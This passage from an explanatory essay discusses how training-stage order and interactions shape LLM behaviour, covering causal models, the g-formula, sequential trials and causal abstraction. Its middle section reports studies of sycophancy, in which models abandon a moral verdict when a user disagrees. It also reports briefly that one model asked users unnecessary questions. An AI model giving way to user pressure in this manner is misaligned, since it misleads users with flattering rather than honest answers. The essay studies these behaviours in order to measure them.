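Forgetting was mostly low (under 10%) or moderate (10–20%), and was generally lower in larger models. Instruction tuning and reasoning training caused more forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, but also corrected many wrong answers to mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was an exception, with substantial forgetting in many areas. Much of this came from the model's failure to follow the prompt, so the knowledge may not have been lost.

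Earlier research on continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks, often found far more forgetting. Harmon and colleagues think those experiments differ from how developers post-train models. Selection probably also contributes to the difference in results, since a developer is unlikely to release a model whose general knowledge has collapsed. The result is reassuring about knowledge in common pipelines, but it doesn't cover refusals or honesty.

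### Properties that settle at different times

One aspect of a behaviour can appear early and another late. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral case and a verdict it had supposedly already reached. They measured how much more often it abandoned the verdict when a user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark.

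In most of the models, this tendency was present before post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the increase in abandoned verdicts grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when training began to include instruction data. The median change from base model to finished model was only 11 points, in either direction. An early check would therefore give a reasonable idea of how sycophantic the finished model will be on average.

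The base model would be a poor guide to which questions the finished model gives way on under pressure. Huang and Cai predicted this pattern from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that change without any pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model from the same base with different post-training removed only 19%. Across the six finished models in this comparison, using the base model never removed more than 15%.

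The pattern persisted much more in five Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT or DPO. In a similar test, the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the error.

A model's internal activity can also depend on its training history even when its behaviour doesn't. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report an easy and a hard property of the same input. The networks became almost perfectly accurate on both, but the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the hard property first narrowed this gap. A researcher who inspects a network's internal activity could therefore mistake a trace of learning order for a difference in what the network does. Such traces may also fade. Sweeney could identify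 the order of two small training steps from the weights in 92% of cases, but then found that the trace faded.

One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's article doubted that machine learning as a whole is either path-dependent or not, since some training processes clearly are and others may not be. The later experiments support this and suggest that path dependence also varies between properties of the same model. Before relying on a mid-training safety check, a developer would need evidence that the measured property predicts the same property in the finished model when the later training stages are the same. That evidence might no longer apply if the developer replaced SFT with RL.

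## Causal models for a sequence of training stages

To predict whether a result will carry over to a different pipeline, a developer needs to know which parts of training change and which stay the same. We can write a pipeline with two stages as

s₁ = f₁(s₀, a₁)

s₂ = f₂(s₁, a₂)

Y = h(s₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the training choices at each stage, such as the SFT data and the RL reward. The state s is everything that later training uses. It always includes the parameters, and it includes the optimizer's running averages if they carry over between stages. Sometimes it has to include an earlier model as well. Before DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage, for example, the state consists of the base model and the RL checkpoint that supplied the training answers. The function h turns the final state into a test score Y. Each function also depends on a training seed, which the notation leaves out.

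### The same mechanism with different effects

The function f₂ is the mechanism of the second stage, and it stays the same whatever happened in the first. The effect of the stage can still vary, because f₂ receives a different checkpoint. Suppose the state is a single number s, the chance that a model solves a task, and RL changes it to s + s(1 − s):

| Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|
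| 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

If SFT raises the chance from 10% to 50%, RL adds 9 percentage points without SFT and 25 with it. The interaction is 16 points, even though RL follows the same rule both times. The effects would be additive only if RL added the same number of points to every starting score. So even if RL works the same way in two pipelines, a developer can't assume that it will produce the same gain in both.

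In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can train other models, the agents prepared checkpoints by midtraining, and every checkpoint then went through the same RL stage. The average reward rose from 0.002 in the first ten steps to 0.131 in the last ten for the base model, and from 0.017 to 0.190 for another checkpoint that started low. But the reward stayed flat or fell for checkpoints that already answered in the expected format, because the RL stage mostly taught that format.

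Whether two checkpoints went through "the same stage" also depends on if the stage is defined by training time or by number of updates. All of them had five hours of RL, but the number of updates in that time ranged from 88 to 273, and checkpoints that wrote very long answers had only about 90.

A causal graph of the two-stage pipeline has arrows from a₁ to s₁, from s₁ and a₂ to s₂, and from s₂ to Y. The graph assumes that a₁ can affect the score only by changing s₁. It doesn't specify the size or sign of an interaction, because an arrow shows only that one variable depends on another. Redundant, complementary and additive choices therefore all have the same graph. To measure the interaction, a developer has to run experiments or assume a particular form for the functions.

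### The effect of a training plan

Let Y(a₁, a₂) be the score that a model would get if the developer used a₁ and then a₂. Statisticians call such scores potential outcomes, since they describe what would happen under each plan whether or not anyone carries it out. In the state model,

Y(a₁, a₂) = h(f₂(f₁(s₀, a₁), a₂))

With two levels per choice, the four potential outcomes are the scores Y₀₀, Y₁₀, Y₀₁ and Y₁₁ used earlier to define an interaction. The effect of a whole training plan is the difference between two of these scores, such as Y₁₁ − Y₀₀. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) points out that the effect of a treatment given over time is defined only relative to another plan, so the treatment has no single effect.

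A static plan fixes both choices in advance, while a dynamic plan follows a rule, such as adding a safety reward in RL only if the model fails a refusal test after SFT. Two on-off choices give four static plans. With one pass-or-fail test between the stages, the developer has four possible rules for the reward (always, never, only after a pass, or only after a fail). Combining these with the two options for the first choice gives eight plans in total.

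Recipes that look fixed often contain such rules. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and reasoning, describes selecting factual questions for RL by scoring 16 answers to each candidate question and discarding any question whose answers all earned the same reward. This rule would select different questions for a different checkpoint, so two models could go through the same RL recipe but train on different data.

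### Choosing a reward after seeing the SFT results

Developers also change their plans when something goes wrong. Reflection AI trained its model on tasks where it had to ask users for missing information, then noticed it asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The team added two graders that penalised this. Such changes make records of past runs hard to interpret. If developers add a safety reward mainly to models that look unsafe, the models with the reward may turn out less safe than the others even if the reward helps.

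Suppose a company has records of 320 training runs that started from many different base models. (The numbers are adapted from an HIV treatment example in *Causal Inference*.) For each run, the company flipped a coin to choose between old and new SFT data, then ran a quick safety test after SFT. It then added a safety reward to RL for 80% of the models that failed the test and 40% of those that passed.

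| SFT data | Quick test | Runs without the reward | Runs with the reward | Average final safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Passed | 24 | 16 | 84 |
| Old | Failed | 24 | 96 | 52 |
| New | Passed | 48 | 32 | 76 |
| New | Failed | 16 | 64 | 44 |

The averages are the same with and without the reward. Neither the new data nor the reward affects the final score, which depends only on the base model. A quarter of the base models end at 84 and always pass the quick test. Another quarter end at 68 and pass only with the new data. The remaining half end at 44 and always fail. The company doesn't know which group a base model belongs to.

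The 96 runs with both changes average 54.7, and the 48 runs with neither average 68.0, so the two changes together appear to lower the average by 13.3 points. This comparison is unfair because the reward went mostly to models that had failed the test. It also creates a false interaction, since the reward appears to lower the average by 11.4 points with the old data and 13.3 with the new.

An analyst might try to correct for this by including the test result in a regression, which gives

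score = 84 − 8 × (new data) − 32 × (failed the test) + 0 × (reward)

The regression reproduces every average in the table and correctly estimates the effect of the reward. But it wrongly shows the new data lowering scores by 8 points. The new data looks harmful in both groups because it moves the middling base models from the failing group to the passing group. These models are worse than the others in the passing group and better than those left in the failing group, so moving them lowers both averages.

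The g-formula avoids both errors. It averages over the test results l that each SFT choice produces:

average Y(a₁, a₂) = sum over l of [ P(l | a₁) × average score given a₁, l and a₂ ]

With the new data, half of all models pass, so the estimate for using both changes is 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. With the old data, a quarter pass, so the estimate for using neither is 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. The difference is zero, which is correct. The formula works because it uses the pass rate among all models with the same SFT data. In the unfair comparison, only a third of the models with both changes had passed, because developers had added the reward mainly to models that failed.

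Robins introduced this method in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986) to study toxic exposure at work. Sick employees tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, but the exposure may have made them sick. Robins reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers and found that arsenic increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, an effect that standard methods had failed to detect.

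If passing the quick test reflects a real and lasting improvement, ordinary regression also misses part of the SFT data's effect. *Time-varying confounding*, a chapter from Oxford's statistics department, explains that including an intermediate result in the regression blocks the part of the first treatment's effect that passes through it. The g-formula keeps this part because it lets the pass rate vary with the SFT data.

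The formula gives the right answer only if the company based its decisions about the reward on information it recorded. If developers also read some of the model's answers and acted on their impressions, the bias could return, and the company couldn't detect it from the records. The company also needs runs with and without the reward for every combination of SFT data and test result. If it had added the reward to every failing model, it couldn't learn how failing models would do without the reward.

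### Sequential trials and copied checkpoints

Random assignment at every stage removes the need to guess why developers made each choice. In medicine, *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies* (Murphy, 2005) proposed trials that randomise each patient again at every decision. In Murphy's example, people with alcohol dependence first receive either medication or behavioural therapy. Two months later, those still drinking heavily either switch to the other treatment or receive both plus a motivational programme. Those who responded get telephone monitoring, with or without counselling.

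Such a trial can reveal delayed effects. For example, therapy might teach people how to use counselling, so that later telephone counselling helps them but not people who started on medication. *A case study of SMART attributes*, an assessment of these trials, notes that a trial covering only one decision can't detect such an interaction. In the arithmetic experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, SFT on two methods similarly gave no advantage until RL taught the model when to use each one.

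Murphy also warns that the best first treatment before a standard second treatment may not be the best first treatment overall. Suppose a developer compares two SFT datasets and gets these scores:

| | Standard RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT dataset A | 70 | 72 |
| SFT dataset B | 66 | 80 |

Working backwards, the developer should choose dataset B, because the best RL stage for B leads to 80 and the best one for A leads to 72. A developer who tests the datasets only with standard RL will choose A instead.

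A patient can receive only one treatment at each decision, so trials have to compare groups, but a developer can copy a checkpoint and continue training it under each option. In the invented records, continuing each SFT checkpoint both with and without the reward would have shown that the reward did nothing, without the g-formula. Copying each base model before SFT would have shown the same for the new data. As with any branched design, the developer would still need several seeds per branch and more than one pretraining run.

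Copying doesn't help if the developer discards checkpoints that look bad. Suppose the developer continues only the models that pass the quick test and then compares their final scores. Models with the new SFT data average 76 and those with the old data average 84, so the new data appears to lower the score by 8 points, even though the developer assigned it at random. A safety test between stages can therefore bias a comparison of the earlier stages. To avoid this, the developer would have to continue at least a random sample of the failing checkpoints and give them extra weight in the analysis.

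### What can stand in for a whole checkpoint

If we know the full state s₁, the earlier history doesn't help predict what the next stage will do. But a state contains billions of numbers, and no two training runs produce the same one. To apply results from one run to another, a developer needs a summary φ(s), such as accuracy or a list of test scores. For the summary to work, any two checkpoints that share it must have the same distribution of final scores under every next stage the developer might choose.

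A summary that has to last through several stages must also predict its own next value. For some function F,

φ(f(s, a)) = F(φ(s), a)

Training the checkpoint and then summarising it gives the same result as predicting the new summary from the old one. With random seeds, the two results need only have the same distribution.

Philosophers and computer scientists study this condition as causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against combining three variables into their sum if different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Averaging three benchmark scores combines them in the same way. They also stress that a summary is valid only for certain interventions. In one of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups that respond differently to advertising. Each group's vote total is an adequate summary if a campaign can only decide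 which advertisements to run. If someone could also change one person's vote, it would be unclear what this action meant at the group level. Similarly, a summary that works for choosing between two RL rewards may fail once the developer also considers fine-tuning on a narrow topic.

Accuracy is often an inadequate summary of a model. Suppose two models each have 50% accuracy. One always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance of solving each question. If RL samples 16 answers per question and learns only from differences in reward, the first model learns nothing and the second can learn from almost every question. The success rate on each question would be a better summary because it distinguishes these two cases.

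Real checkpoints also differ in ways that their scores don't show. In the experiments by Acikgoz and colleagues, students prepared by distillation had similar accuracy to those prepared by SFT before RL, but not after. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its SFT examples to make it shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the model's initial rating in comparisons with other chatbots, but the rating rose much faster under the same RL recipe.

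In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), accuracy after SFT had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy after RL. The two may still be related, since a real correlation can go undetected in a small set of configurations. SFT still had a large effect. Accuracy after RL was 69.3% when SFT used just eight corrupted examples that taught only the answer format, compared with 35.0% without SFT.

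Better summaries may exist. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that two other measurements taken after SFT predicted the results of RL more reliably than accuracy: the loss on held-out reasoning examples and the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts. They improved R², the share of variation explained, by up to 0.5.

The frequency of particular behaviours probably belongs in the summary too. Reflection AI wanted its model to admit when it didn't know an answer, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. The model rarely declined, which left RL little to reinforce, so the team first added SFT examples, about two thirds of which declined to answer. Two equally accurate checkpoints could respond very differently to this reward if only one of them ever declines.

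### Interactions caused by a coarse summary

A poor summary can create an apparent interaction. Murphy shows this with invented figures for patients who are still drinking heavily after their first treatment. Each figure is the percentage of days without alcohol:

| First treatment | Then switch | Then step up |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Behavioural therapy | 15.8% | 13.3% |

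In Murphy's example, the effect of stepping up depends on the patient's home life, not on the first treatment. Compared with switching, stepping up adds 10 points for people with a structured home life and subtracts 5 for people with a chaotic one, whichever treatment came first. Yet on average, stepping up is better than switching after medication and worse after therapy, which is a crossover interaction.

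The interaction appears because "still drinking heavily" describes a different mix of patients in each row. Medication fails for 30% of both types of patient, so the two types are equally common among its failures. Therapy fails for 10% of people with structured lives and 50% of those with chaotic lives, so five sixths of its failures have chaotic lives. Measuring the patients better would remove this crossover, although no change of scale can. Similarly, if an RL reward helps failing checkpoints from one SFT dataset and harms those from another, this may be because the two groups failed the test for different reasons.

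The effect of changing a coarse summary can also depend on how it is changed. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers two averages, X̄ of X₁ and X₂, and Ȳ of Y₁ and Y₂, where X₁ affects Y₁ and Y₂ affects X₂. Raising X̄ through X₁ changes Ȳ, but raising it by the same amount through X₂ does not, so "the effect of X̄ on Ȳ" has no definite value. Similarly, a developer could raise SFT accuracy to 80% with more examples, distillation or training on the test, and each may lead to a different result after RL.

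No practical summary will meet the condition exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows a summary to be wrong by a limited amount, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) examines ways to measure that error. A developer could estimate the error by finding checkpoints with matching summaries but different histories and putting them through the same next stage. If two matching checkpoints end 8 points apart, any prediction based on the summary must be wrong by at least 4 points for at least one of them.

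The refusal experiment by Lu and colleagues comes close to this test. Two copies of a model had nearly the same refusal rate after SFT, but DPO then lowered the rate by about 8 points more in one copy than in the other. Anyone predicting refusals after DPO from the SFT rate would have been wrong by about 4 points for at least one copy. The result could differ with another next stage, so developers would need to repeat the comparison for each kind of training they plan to use. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends judging a checkpoint more directly, by its potential for later training. A developer can try a short version of the next stage, although this shows only how the checkpoint responds to that stage.

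### Counting training histories

Without a valid summary, every different history could produce a different response to the next stage. The number of histories rises quickly when order matters. Suppose a developer has k optional stages and can use each at most once. There are 2ᵏ ways to choose which ones to use. If order counts too, the number of histories is

sum over j from 0 to k of k! / (k − j)!

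where j is the number of stages used. For three stages this is 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16.

| Optional stages | Subsets | Ordered histories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 |

If a stage can repeat, as in the K2-Horizon recipe that alternated mathematics and code, the number has no upper limit. The table also leaves out the settings within each stage.

Developers can test only a few of these histories, so they have to rely on assumptions about the rest. For five optional stages, these assumptions reduce the count as follows:

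| Assumption | What remains to estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 326 scores |
| One particular stage always comes first | 65 scores |
| Order never matters | 32 scores |
| Only the last two stages matter | 26 scores |
| Effects of single stages and ordered pairs add up | 26 numbers |
| Order never matters, and effects of single stages and pairs add up | 16 numbers |

A developer can set a rule for which stage comes first, but the results will then apply only to pipelines that follow that rule. The other assumptions are claims about how training works, and they can be wrong. Fu and colleagues reversed the order of SFT and RL, and their results contradict the assumption that order never matters. Feng and colleagues found that early exposure to music data still made a difference after two more stages, which is evidence against the short-memory assumption.

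*Causal Inference* discusses an even stronger assumption, that only the total amount of treatment matters. With 100 monthly decisions about whether to treat a patient, there are 2¹⁰⁰ static plans but only 101 possible totals. For training data, the assumption would mean that the amount of each dataset matters but its timing doesn't. The reversal test by Lu and colleagues contradicts this.

More generally, Murphy explains that if a summary of the current state captures everything in the past that affects the future, researchers can sometimes combine separate experiments, one for each decision. One team could measure how SFT choices change the summary, and another could measure how RL affects models with each value of the summary. Neither would have to run the whole pipeline. But if the summary leaves out something that affects RL, the combined prediction can be wrong even if both teams measure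 correctly.

### Learning from released models

Many companies have already trained models with different choices, and comparing these models takes far less compute than training new ones. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open base models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's size, architecture and training data, and fitted a regression based on decision trees to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks from these features.

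Using architecture and data as well as size and token count to predict benchmark scores reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 points on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and from 4.0 to 3.5 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU. An error of 3.5 points is still larger than the effect of many training choices. Models with more code in their training data did better at programming but worse on several language tests, and 15–25% code seemed a good compromise.

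These results show what predicts a score, but they don't show how the score would change if a developer changed the data. Companies that train on more code may also filter their data better or have trained their models more recently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each released model combines many decisions and that popular choices change over time. They also lacked details about how the models were optimized.

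Some of their predictors are results of training. To estimate the data mix of poorly documented models, they had each model write thousands of texts without a prompt and classified the output. The share of web-like text correlated with the real share of web data (r = 0.92), so this is a reasonable way to fill gaps. But what a model writes also depends on its other training choices, so including these estimates in a regression can distort the estimated effects of those choices, just as the quick safety test did in the invented records.

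Selective release can also distort the comparison. Suppose choices A and B each add 10 points to a score of 50 and don't interact, and companies release only models that score at least 60. The released models with A score 60 or 70, averaging 65 if the two kinds are equally common. The released models without A all have B and score 60, so A appears to add 5 points instead of 10. Nobody can estimate the interaction from the released models alone, because the model with neither choice is missing. Liu and colleagues checked whether small, noisy results had exaggerated the effects of architecture, but note that they can't correct for models that nobody trained or reported.

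They then tested two of their findings by pretraining models with 460 million parameters on different data mixes. These runs largely confirmed the pattern for code. They also mostly confirmed that more web data goes with worse results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, although the loss was slightly lower with 50% web data than with 30%. Comparing many existing models is a good use of observational work because it suggests which choices to test in controlled experiments.

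However, the new runs were small and stopped after 10 billion tokens of a schedule designed for 100 billion. The study also left out post-trained models, so it can't show whether the best share of code would be the same after SFT and RL. A similar study of finished models would need records of every stage, including abandoned runs and the test results that led companies to abandon them, but companies rarely publish such records.
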